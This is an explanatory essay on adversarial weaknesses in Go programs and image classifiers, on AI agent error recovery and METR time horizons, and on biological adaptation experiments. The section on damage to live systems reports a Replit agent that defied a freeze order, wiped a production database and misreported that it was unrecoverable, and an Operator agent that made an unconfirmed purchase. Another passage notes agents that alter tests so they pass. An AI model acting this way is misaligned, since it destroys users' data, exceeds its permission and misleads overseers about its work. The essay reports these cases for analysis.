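KataGo moved to a transformer design in August 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of the new networks against a freshly trained adversary, so it is unknown whether the ring attack still works on them. KataGo's October 2025 release also added an experimental feature that stores a correction when a search fixes one of the network's blind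 spots, and applies it to earlier positions as well. This lets the program adapt slightly during use, which the frozen programs in these experiments could not do.

Tseng and colleagues had suggested training populations of varied players instead of one program against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in the fighting game Street Fighter. These players were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but for each of them, an opponent trained specifically to beat it eventually won more than half its fights. That is a lower threshold than 97%, and the opponent could train until it stopped improving, so the methods may still greatly increase the training an attack needs. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models trained against attackers that kept learning also resisted unfamiliar attacks better than models trained against fixed ones.

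The programs are still well ahead in normal play. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received two extra stones and more time because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). He won two of the three games, apparently without a trick like the ring attack. Pelrine, by contrast, had beaten a KataGo program after giving it nine stones.

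### Average strength and worst cases

Self-play trains a program on the positions that good players reach. Fixing a weakness that matters in one game in a thousand can raise the win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so training barely rewards the fix. But an opponent who can steer the game towards that weakness makes it matter in nearly every game. A win rate against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor predictor of how a program will do against someone looking for its mistakes.

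Game theorists define a strategy's exploitability as how much the best possible opponent would gain against it beyond the fair result of the game. Averaged over both colours, two perfect Go players would each win half their games. An adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 47.3 percentage points. Such experiments can only give a lower limit, because a better attack than those tried may exist. In theory, idealised forms of self-play reach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has around 10^172 possible positions, so no actual training run comes close to doing so.

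Image classifiers have the same weakness. A colour photograph 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker works out which way to nudge each number to favour a wrong label, then changes all of them by an amount too small to see. If each nudge raises the wrong label's score by 0.0001, together they raise it by about 15, often enough to change the answer. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. So a classifier can handle noisy photographs well and still fail on one that looks clean. Defences have a poor record here too. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested automated attackers against a collection of defended classifiers, and one that had labelled 93% of images correctly got none right after the strongest attack. The attackers made no progress against a few of the others.

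### Human blind spots and ordinary use

People also have blind spots. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even after one has measured them. An experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues found that the kind of subtle image changes that mislead classifiers also influence human perception. Nobody has searched a human player for weaknesses the way Wang and colleagues searched KataGo. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagines a simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that an attacker could query millions of times. Such a search might well reveal a losing habit that no opponent has noticed.

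This is a good objection to treating the original attack as proof that machines are more brittle than people, but it does not explain what happened afterwards. The programs' slow generalisation from a known mistake is better evidence of a difference from people than the mistake itself. A person who loses a large ring of stones is likely to be wary of the next one, even if it has a different shape. The frozen KataGo programs could not learn between games, and those retrained on many examples still lost to variations that amateurs handle easily.

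A worst case found by an optimiser hardly matters in ordinary use of Go programs. Large rings are so rare in professional games that one can make the news, and people who review their games with KataGo lose almost nothing when it misjudges one. It matters more when somebody stands to gain from causing the failure. Pelrine needed no access to the program he beat on the public server, so keeping a system private may not protect it if attackers can study a similar one.

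A change in conditions can also expose a weakness without an attacker, as when the robot policies failed after a camera moved. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) tested game-playing agents from altered starting positions. Some agents trained by self-play scored close to zero, while agents trained with more varied partners held up better. An algorithm had chosen those positions to make the agents do badly, so the scores do not show how often such positions would arise by chance. How much such a weakness matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how often the system runs. A mistake in one game per thousand does little harm in a Go program, but a self-driving car that made a fatal mistake once every thousand trips would be too dangerous to use.

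## How AI agents cope when a step goes wrong

KataGo often failed to detect that it was losing until it was too late, and AI agents have the same difficulty in more practical settings. An agent reads the result of each step before choosing the next, so it can correct course partway through a task if it detects the mistake.

### The loop and where errors enter it

At each step, the language model processes its instructions and a record of what it has done so far, then selects the next action. If the action requires a tool, the model generates a request, such as a database query or a click on a button. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold, carries out the request and adds the result to the record. This repeats with the longer record until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

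Many agents' only memory is the record of their past actions, because the model itself does not change as it works. In one simulated robot test, a language model that had lost this record kept repeating the same failed attempt to put down a block.

AI agents recover most easily from errors when a tool fails openly. Suppose a company with 4,000 employees hands its payroll to an agent. If the bank's server times out, the agent reads the error message and tries again. A misleading success message is harder to deal with. If the bank replies "file received" after reading only the first 2,000 lines, the record contains no sign that half the staff will go unpaid.

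Web pages change. If a bank moves its "submit" button and puts "save as draft" in its place, a script that clicks on a fixed spot every month will save a draft each time, while an agent that reads the page will probably find the right button. The agent's own earlier mistakes can be the hardest to catch, because it treats them as facts in later steps. If it mistakes an annual salary for a monthly one at step 5, the totals it compares at step 50 will still agree, because they all come from the same wrong figure.

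An AI agent can work out a response to a problem nobody foresaw, while an error handler contains only the responses a programmer chose in advance. If an employee's start date is blank, the agent could look for it in the employee's contract and pay everyone else in the meantime. Most error handlers also run rarely, whereas the agent handles the blank date with the same model it has just used for hundreds of ordinary records.

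But an agent that can look up a missing date can also make one up, which the old program never did, and an invented date would pass every later check. A fixed handler also responds the same way whenever the same error occurs in the same state, so one test of that case is much more informative than one test of an agent.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, an agent has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of completing 100 steps. If it catches and undoes nine errors in ten, the chance that a step does lasting damage falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing rises to 0.999^100, or 90%. Over 1,000 steps, the same recovery rate raises the chance of success from about 1 in 23,000 to 37%.

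If an agent has an error rate of e per step and catches and undoes a share r of its errors, it completes n steps with probability (1 − e(1 − r))^n. Raising r from 0 to 0.9 therefore helps as much as cutting the error rate by 90%. But catching an error and undoing it are separate abilities. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and can reverse half of those has an r of 0.45. With an error rate of 1% per step, it completes 100 steps 58% of the time.

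The formula assumes that steps are independent and that attempts at recovery do no harm. Neither assumption is quite true. For example, an agent that has misunderstood a file will probably misunderstand it again when it checks.

### Time horizons and Ord's half-life

METR, a research institute in Berkeley, California, has produced the best-known measurements of agents on long tasks, which it expresses as time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually defines a task's length as the average time of their successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty rather than the agent's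 working time, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour.

A 50% success rate is too low for most work, so it also matters how long a task an agent can complete more reliably. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate this. He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If h is the 50% horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h). This is the same calculation as before,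 with minutes in place of steps.

On this model, the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. An AI agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have an 80% success rate on tasks of about 9 hours and a 99% success rate on tasks of about 23 minutes.

In a February 2026 note, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits Gus Hamilton with the analysis that persuaded him to give up the constant rate. Hamilton added a second parameter, k, so that the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is lower, the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k clearly below 1. The values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved.

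METR also publishes 80% horizons, which allow a comparison. The table applies both versions to four models.

| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% predicted, constant rate | 80% predicted, k = 0.6 | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 48 min | 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 10 min |
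| Gemini 3.1 Pro (March 2026) | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 53 min | 53 min | 1 h 30 min |

Assuming a constant rate is too optimistic in all four cases. The newer version does better for three and worse for Gemini. With k at 0.6, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success corresponds to about 4 hours at 80% and 1.4 minutes at 99%.

Neither 99% figure is reliable. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and their estimates at the 99% level differ by a factor of 20. METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

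Hamilton's analysis also puts k at about 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would succeed about 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long as that horizon, and the agent about 6%. On tasks a tenth as long, the agent would do better, with 84% against 74%. People's performance falls more gradually as tasks get longer, which is graceful degradation, but it starts falling earlier. Some of people's failures on short tasks may come from gaps in specialist knowledge.

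A k below 1 does not necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, because the curve compares different tasks and does not track when each run went wrong. If an agent finds some tasks nearly impossible at any length and others easy, the average over all of them will look like a falling failure rate.

METR's data suggest that this is at least part of the explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This makes retrying less useful than the average success rate would imply. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If it always succeeded at a third of tasks, always failed at a third and had a 50% chance on the rest, its average would still be 50%, but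 three attempts would produce a success only 62.5% of the time. In both cases, somebody would still have to recognise the successful attempt.

The horizons are uncertain too. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR (2026) introduced in January were eight hours or longer. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

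Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. The estimate of 23 minutes at 99% falls within this range, so it doesn't help much in deciding which short tasks to trust an agent with.

### Tests with broken tools and repeated runs

Time horizons reflect every cause of failure together. Rabanser and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by deliberately breaking the agents' tools. They used two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running calculations. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline's customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers kept 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

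The models' good results in the fault tests are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because few of the faults reached the agent. A layer of software between the agent and its tools produced a fault in 20% of calls, but it also retried each faulty call up to three times before the agent saw anything. The first retry had a 30% chance of success, the second 50% and the third 70%. All three would fail in 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures. On a task with 20 calls, roughly two agents in three would never have seen a failure. Those that did could usually succeed by calling the tool again.

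Most of the faults were also easy to recognise. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and refused connections made up 90%. Cut-off or empty responses, which an agent might mistake for a real answer, made up 7%, or about one call in 700 after the retries. The tests therefore show that agents cope with tools that fail in obvious ways, but show little about how they handle misleading success messages. Rabanser and colleagues also renamed data fields and changed date and time formats, which did little harm to most models. They acknowledge that their disturbances cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

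Inconsistency was a bigger weakness. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, with randomness in its word choice turned off where the model allowed it. With all the models, agents often failed tasks that they solved on other attempts. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

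Benchmarks can hide this if they count one success in several attempts as a pass. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. The 59% figure matters more to a company that runs the task every day.

Rewording did more harm on tasks that allowed more freedom. It had little effect on most of the leading models in the airline tasks, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but it made several models do much worse on GAIA. A slight misreading there can lead the agent to run a different web search, and later steps then build on the results.

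The researchers also asked each agent, after it finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Newer models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but they still have trouble telling which tasks went wrong. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing failures from successes, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent that cannot tell the two apart will often report success wrongly. It also cannot achieve a high r in the formula for long tasks, because it has no reason to go back and fix anything.

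### Damage to live systems

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it ran commands that wiped the live production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he tried the platform's rollback feature and recovered it.

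Lemkin published his exchanges with the agent as they happened, so the incident is unusually well documented. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked after some queries returned no data. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context. The agent took an action that was, as far as it could tell, irreversible, and then gave a wrong report of the damage. If Lemkin had believed the report, he would have lost the data for good.

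An ordinary script could also have wiped the database, but only if someone had written the command in advance. The agent could write the command itself, just as it can write a repair. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent experimenting with an application could no longer reach live data, even if it used poor judgement.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, caused a much smaller loss the same year. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs. It was supposed to ask him to confirm any purchase, but it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery, without doing so.

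Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing could have revealed both weaknesses before release. For example, testers could have reworded an instruction not to delete a database and checked whether the agent still obeyed it. This is plausible, but the researchers matched their measures to the incidents afterwards and did not test either product as it was at the time. The relevant test is easy to name once the outcome is known, as Cook warned about accidents in general.

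In airline tests, newer models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Refunding the wrong amount is an easy mistake to make, and it is awkward to undo because the money has already left the company.

### Recovery without help

Agents could not complete METR's longer tasks unless they recovered from many of their mistakes without help. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem, and understanding the later problems requires remembering what has already been tried. The agent changes the code, runs it, reads the new error and revises its diagnosis. If such a run takes 500 actions and the agent never recovers from a mistake, each action needs a 99.86% chance of being right for the run to succeed half the time.

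Mistakes are unusually easy to recover from in programming. A test usually reveals within minutes that a change has broken something, and the agent can easily restore the previous version of a file, so both r and the chance of noticing the mistake are high. By contrast, a customer who receives the wrong refund may not mention it for weeks, if ever.

Even in programming, a passing test is sometimes misleading, because an agent told to make a program pass its tests may alter the tests or find another way to get the score without doing the work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for this kind of cheating in its runs. Human reviewers then check the suspicious runs and correct the scores. Companies that accept an agent's work because it passes tests may not check for cheating in this way.

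### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

METR's 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. In Hamilton's analysis, too, all the horizons lengthen in proportion if k stays at 0.6. Kinniment and colleagues report that the 50% horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If the 99% horizon doubled as quickly, it would reach an hour in about five months starting from 23 minutes, or in about 20 months starting from 1.4 minutes.

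Rabanser and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Over 24 months of releases, their overall reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose a great deal. The reliability score improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A time horizon depends on how often an agent fails at tasks of a given length. The reliability scores describe the nature of the failures and, as far as possible, exclude how often they happen. Suppose one model succeeds at half of its one-hour tasks and its successor at half of its ten-hour tasks. The successor is much more dependable for someone who still needs one-hour tasks done, but someone who moves on to ten-hour tasks will again see about half of them fail, and each failure will waste more work.

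The nature of failures may matter less once they are rare enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider this objection in *New Paper*, a summary of an earlier version of the study. They think an agent working alone where the stakes are high would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. They acknowledge that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they reject that projection because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. That is a reasonable guess based on other kinds of engineering, but two years of data are not enough to settle it.

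Ordinary work is harder than the benchmarks in other ways. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

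An agent's mistakes matter more when no one checks its work before it takes effect. Coding assistants became popular while they still made frequent mistakes, because a programmer could read each change and reject it. No one reviews the refunds that an agent issues overnight, so the same error rate would lose the company money.

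## Animals that recover from conditions their ancestors never met

An AI agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but an animal has to carry on with the body it has. Biologists have looked for the limits of animals' ability to adapt by putting them in conditions their ancestors probably never met. In two of the best-known experiments, flatworms regrew their heads in a poison, and tadpoles learned to use an eye near the tail. A simpler experiment, in which people throw balls while wearing prism goggles, allows much finer measurement. In each case, the animal may be using an old response to deal with a new condition, as when skin heals a cut from broken glass.

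### Flatworms in barium

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow any part of the body, including the head and brain. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2019) put planarians in a solution of barium chloride, and their heads rapidly broke down. The researchers then kept the headless worms in fresh barium solution. The worms grew new heads, which the barium did not harm.

Cells keep a voltage across their outer membrane, largely by letting potassium ions out through protein pores called channels. A barium ion is about the same size as a potassium ion, but it sticks in many of these channels and blocks them. In the worms' heads, the voltage collapsed and the cells died. Emmons-Bell and colleagues proposed that overexcitation killed the cells, and tested this with drugs. When they blocked calcium and chloride channels, heads survived their first exposure to barium. When they blocked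 a family of channels called TRPM in worms that had adapted, the worms lost their tolerance. These tests are better evidence than a list of genes that changed, because they indicate that some of the changes were necessary.

Recovery was slow. According to the data record for *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria*, the tolerant heads had fully grown by 35 days, whereas a planarian usually replaces a cut-off head in a week or two. For much of those 35 days the worms had no eyes and no brain, but they lived in a laboratory dish without predators, and somebody changed the solution. A comparison with computers should count this help, just as it counts the help of engineers who restart a server.

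*Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor* (Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin, 2026) describes a new version of the experiment, in which the researchers kept 50 worms in barium, each in its own dish. Most lost their heads and regrew them. Some died, but the paper does not say how many. After 23 days, the researchers measured how active each gene was in 12 worms with new heads. The worms came from a single clone, so genetic differences in resistance are unlikely to explain which ones survived.

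Only 132 of 39,721 genes differed in activity between these worms and untreated ones. Of those, 42 had also changed in worms that had regrown from a piece of tail in plain water, so the other 90 seem specific to barium. The 2019 study did not include this comparison, so some of the changes it found may have come from regrowing a head rather than from barium.

The condition was almost certainly new. Natural fresh water usually contains tens of micrograms of barium per litre, and the 2026 solution contained about 137 milligrams, over a thousand times as much. But the problems barium causes are much older, since every freshwater animal has to keep its ions in balance, and injury or lack of oxygen can also make a cell's voltage collapse. Other poisons, including the drug chloroquine, make planarian heads break down too. The new part of the worms' response could be the particular combination of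 genes they turned up and down.

### How the worms could find the right genes

Michael Levin, the Tufts University biologist whose laboratory ran both barium experiments, considers this a serious puzzle. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he asks how cells know "which genes to regulate to resolve their physiological stressor". They could not find out by trying combinations at random, because if each of the 39,721 genes could become more active, become less active or stay the same, the number of combinations would have about 19,000 digits.

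But the cells may not need to search. Suppose a cell has a set point for calcium, meaning a level that its internal chemistry works to maintain, and adjusts each relevant gene by this rule:

change in gene activity = k × (set point − actual level)

The constant k is positive for genes whose proteins let calcium in and negative for genes whose proteins pump it out. If the set point is 100 units and barium pushes the level up to 160, the cell makes fewer calcium channels and more pumps until the level returns to 100, even though the rule doesn't refer to barium. Similarly, a thermostat turns on the heater when a room is cold, whatever the cause. Both can fail when the disturbance is too large. If the room has lost its roof, for example, the heater may run at full power and the room stay cold.

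This kind of feedback would explain why the worms ended up so alike. Kapsetaki and colleagues wanted to know whether individual worms find different solutions. Ten of the 12 had similar patterns of gene activity. The other two formed a second group, but two worms are too few to show that a second solution exists. Worms that regrew their heads alongside 29 others differed consistently from isolated worms in the activity of only two genes.

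An inherited programme for dealing with ion disturbances would produce the same uniformity. Following a single worm from collapse to recovery could distinguish the two explanations by showing whether its gene activity overshoots and corrects itself or goes through a fixed sequence. This is currently impossible because measuring gene activity destroys the worm. The researchers also sampled only worms that had fully recovered, so there is no record of what went wrong in those that died.

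Feedback can work only if the cell has something left to adjust, such as a different part that can do the blocked part's job. The neuroscientists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued in 2001 that living things have degeneracy, meaning different parts that can do the same job, at every level. According to the 2019 data record, the adapted worms changed their use of several kinds of ion channel and pump, including a potassium channel that barium does not block. If all their potassium channels had been identical, barium would have blocked every one, and making more would not have helped.

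*Network, degeneracy and bow tie* reports that Edelman applied the idea to 22 phenomena, from the genetic code to human communication. Cells, for example, can make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, in two ways. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* explains that the two routes differ in efficiency and by-products. One works without oxygen, so a sprinter's muscles can keep going when the blood cannot supply enough. *Multistability and metastability* adds examples from movement. Different combinations of muscles can produce the same motion, and nerve circuits can generate the same rhythm with many different connection strengths.

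There is therefore good evidence that degeneracy is common, but the list is so broad that it is hard to think of a biological system that would not qualify. Some entries are also weak. The genetic code has 61 three-letter words for 20 amino acids, but the synonyms do almost the same job in all conditions, which makes them closer to redundancy. Edelman and Gally's idea explains why an animal has alternatives but not how it switches to the right one, which still requires some form of feedback or selection.

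### Eyes near a tadpole's tail

In 2013 Levin and Douglas Blackiston, also at Tufts, tested whether a brain can use an eye in the wrong place. Science News' *Tadpoles with eyes in their tails see the light* notes that researchers had been moving frog eyes around the body for decades, but nobody had shown that the moved eyes worked. Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013) describes the method. Blackiston and Levin took tissue that would become an eye from one frog embryo, grafted it onto the rear of another and removed the second embryo's own eyes. A fluorescent protein in the grafts showed where their nerves went. Each tadpole then swam in a dish lit partly red and partly blue, and received a mild shock whenever it entered the red part, so a tadpole that could tell the colours apart could learn to stay in the blue.

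About 95% of the tadpoles with eyes grafted onto their tails did not learn. Live Science's *Whoa! Mutant Tadpoles Sprout Eyeballs on Their Tails* gives the number of tadpoles as 134, and Popular Science's *Scientists Put A Working Eyeball On A Tadpole's Tail* reports that seven learned. About half of the grafts had grown no nerves, and about a quarter had grown nerves towards the gut. No nerves from the grafts reached the brain, but in 31 tadpoles they had reached the spinal cord, and six of the seven that learned were in this group.

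A 5% success rate would not be convincing by itself, because 5% of blinded tadpoles with no graft passed a similar test in a later experiment. Which tadpoles learned is much better evidence. If the nerves had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 1,700 chance that at least six of the seven learners were among those 31 tadpoles.

In the later experiment, described in *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017) tried to raise the success rate by giving some of the tadpoles zolmitriptan, a migraine drug that activates receptors for the signalling chemical serotonin. The drug made nerves from 40% of the grafts spread through the tail and trunk, compared with fewer than 5% of untreated grafts. The researchers repeated the colour test, which took 12 hours including rests, and added a second test in which tadpoles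 could follow a pattern of triangles rotating beneath the dish.

| Tadpoles | Learned to avoid red | Followed the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% | 80% |
| Blinded, no graft | 5% | 38% |
| Grafted eye only | 11% | 32% |
| Grafted eye with drug-induced nerve growth | 33% | 57% |

Without the drug, tadpoles with a grafted eye did not do significantly better than blind ones on either test. With the drug, eight of 24 learned the colour task. The drug did not help learning in general, since tadpoles with normal eyes learned somewhat less often when they had taken it. But it might have sharpened some other sense of light, and the experiment had no group of blinded tadpoles that received the drug but no eye, which would have helped to test this.

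Tadpoles can also sense light without their eyes. *Type II Opsins in the Eye, the Pineal Complex and the Skin* describes light-sensitive proteins in the skin and in the pineal complex, a small organ in the head. In *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type*, albino tadpoles still preferred the dark after researchers cut their optic nerves. A tadpole's nervous system therefore already receives light signals from outside the eyes, so signals from an eye near the tail are less unfamiliar to it than they might seem.

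The surgery also took place while the tadpoles' brains were still forming. They had never learned to see with eyes in the head, so they had nothing to unlearn. An adult frog that lost its eyes and then received one on its back would be a much harder test of adaptability. The closest evidence from adults comes from blind people who use a camera that turns images into vibrations or weak currents on the skin or tongue. Blackiston and colleagues cite studies in which such people could time their movements to catch a ball rolling off a surface.

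Levin wondered how the brain recognises that signals arriving from near the gut are visual. Each packet of data in a computer network starts with a header describing its contents, and nerve signals might carry something similar. But the brain would not need to identify the signals as visual to learn the colour task. It would only need to receive different signals in red and blue light and associate the red-light signal with the shock, as animals can with any of their senses. Following a rotating pattern requires more, because the signal has to carry the direction of movement, but the evidence that the tadpoles can do it is weaker, with about 25 in each group.

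### Growing in many directions and keeping what works

The grafted eyes could not have contained a plan for connecting to the spinal cord from the tail. Their nerves grew in various directions, and some happened to arrive somewhere useful. Nerves often grow this way in normal development too. They send out more branches than the animal needs, and those that form working connections survive while many others wither. This process produces many variants, tests them, and keeps the ones that work.

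The tadpole experiments are good evidence for only the first of these steps. Blackiston and colleagues photographed the drug-treated grafts every day for eight days. Nerves were visible from the fourth day and kept branching. The pictures do not show useless branches dying back, and in 2013 a quarter of the grafts grew towards the gut without being stopped.

The immune system carries out all three steps. Each antibody-producing cell builds its antibody from a random choice of gene segments. In people, one half of the antibody comes in about 5,500 combinations and the other half in about 320, which gives nearly 1.8 million pairs. Random changes where the segments join raise the total far higher. When a germ enters the body, the few cells whose antibodies fit it multiply. Their descendants mutate, and those whose antibodies fit better multiply more.

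The immune system can respond to molecules that an animal's ancestors never met. In the early 20th century the immunologist Karl Landsteiner attached synthetic chemicals to proteins and injected them into animals, which made antibodies that recognised the chemicals. The animals could not have inherited specific defences against molecules that chemists had just invented. The details of the response were new, but the process that produced it is hundreds of millions of years old.

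Selection is wasteful and slow. A first antibody response takes a week or more, and some infections kill sooner. Selection also depends on a suitable test. For antibodies, the test is whether they bind to their target, which the cell can detect. When the test is wrong, the immune system can select cells that attack the body's own tissues, as in autoimmune disease.

Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of antibodies, later applied the same reasoning to the brain. In his theory of neuronal group selection, experience strengthens some groups of nerve cells from a large and varied supply. The theory depends on degeneracy, because selection needs many different groups that could each do the same job to some extent.

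### Prism goggles

Correcting a throw is much faster than growing a nerve, because the brain receives feedback on its error after every attempt. Spang, Wischhusen and Fahle (2017), in *Limited Plasticity of Prismatic Visuomotor Adaptation*, had people throw soft balls at a small spot on a wall two metres away, first without and then with prism goggles that shifted their view by about 16 degrees. With prisms that shifted the view to the right, the first throw missed by 14 degrees on average, or half a metre. The error shrank quickly at first and then more slowly. After 120 throws it averaged about one degree, or less than four centimetres, and a small error remained after 240.

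When the participants took off the goggles, their first throws missed by 10 or 11 degrees in the opposite direction. This after-effect is the best evidence of adaptation, because people who had only been aiming to one side on purpose could have stopped as soon as the goggles came off.

A common model of motor learning can explain both the fast start and the leftover error. Let s be the error with no correction, c the correction the brain currently applies, and e = s − c the error it sees. After each throw the brain keeps a fraction A of its correction and adds a fraction B of the error, so the new correction is Ac + Be. The correction stops growing when forgetting and learning balance, which leaves an error of

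e = s(1 − A) / (1 − A + B)

If s is 14 degrees and, after each throw, the brain forgets 1% of its correction (A = 0.99) and makes up 15% of the error (B = 0.15), the error falls to 3.2 degrees after ten throws and 1.3 after 20, then levels off at about 0.9. Spang and colleagues estimated from their data that it would level off at about 0.8. The model also predicts an after-effect of 13 degrees, which is more than they observed, probably because part of the correction was deliberate and people stopped making it when they knew the goggles were off.

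Spang and colleagues report averages, so it is unclear whether any individual failed to adapt. Some patients do fail to adapt. Martin, Keating and colleagues (1996), in *Throwing while looking through prisms. I. Focal olivocerebellar lesions impair adaptation*, gave a similar task to people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, or to the nerves that supply it, and found that the damage impaired adaptation.

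Prism goggles are the least new of the three conditions, because people's ancestors also had to correct their aim. Arms grow and muscles tire, so the brain has to keep making corrections throughout life. Water also shifts the apparent position of a fish, and people who hunt with spears have to learn to allow for this. The brain can correct a miss in the same way whatever caused it.

This adaptation can also be narrow. Spang and colleagues cite studies in which people who had adapted by throwing still missed when they pointed, and adaptation with one finger did not carry over to another finger of the same hand. The Go programs that learned to resist one ring attack and then lost to the next had a similar weakness, but a person can correct the new error within minutes.

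### Whether tissues have goals

Levin thinks feedback and selection are part of a larger process in which groups of cells pursue anatomical goals. In his view, the cells store a description of the body they are supposed to build, detect how the current body differs from it, and work to reduce the difference, sometimes by means they have never used before.

Besides the barium worms, Levin cites tadpoles whose facial organs researchers had scrambled. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, the organs moved along unusual paths and stopped when the face was roughly normal. *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* also mentions newts with extra sets of chromosomes, whose cells are larger than usual. Their kidney tubes keep the normal width because fewer cells form their circumference. When the cells are largest, a single cell bends around to form the tube.

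The Scientist reported in 2017 that Levin's laboratory cut up planarian worms and briefly gave them a drug that blocks electrical communication between cells. Of these worms, 72% regrew normally, 25% grew two heads and 3% did not regrow. The normal-looking worms had normal tissues and normal activity in the main genes that distinguish head from tail, but some grew two heads when the researchers cut them again, long after the drug had gone. The researchers concluded that a pattern of voltages across the worm stored the altered body plan.

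One objection is that reaching the same end from different starting points does not require a goal, since a marble released anywhere in a bowl will settle at the bottom. Levin's examples are harder to explain this way, because the organs took new routes and the newt's kidney used a different number of cells. Still, each cell may be responding only to its neighbours, which could produce a normal face without any tissue containing a description of one.

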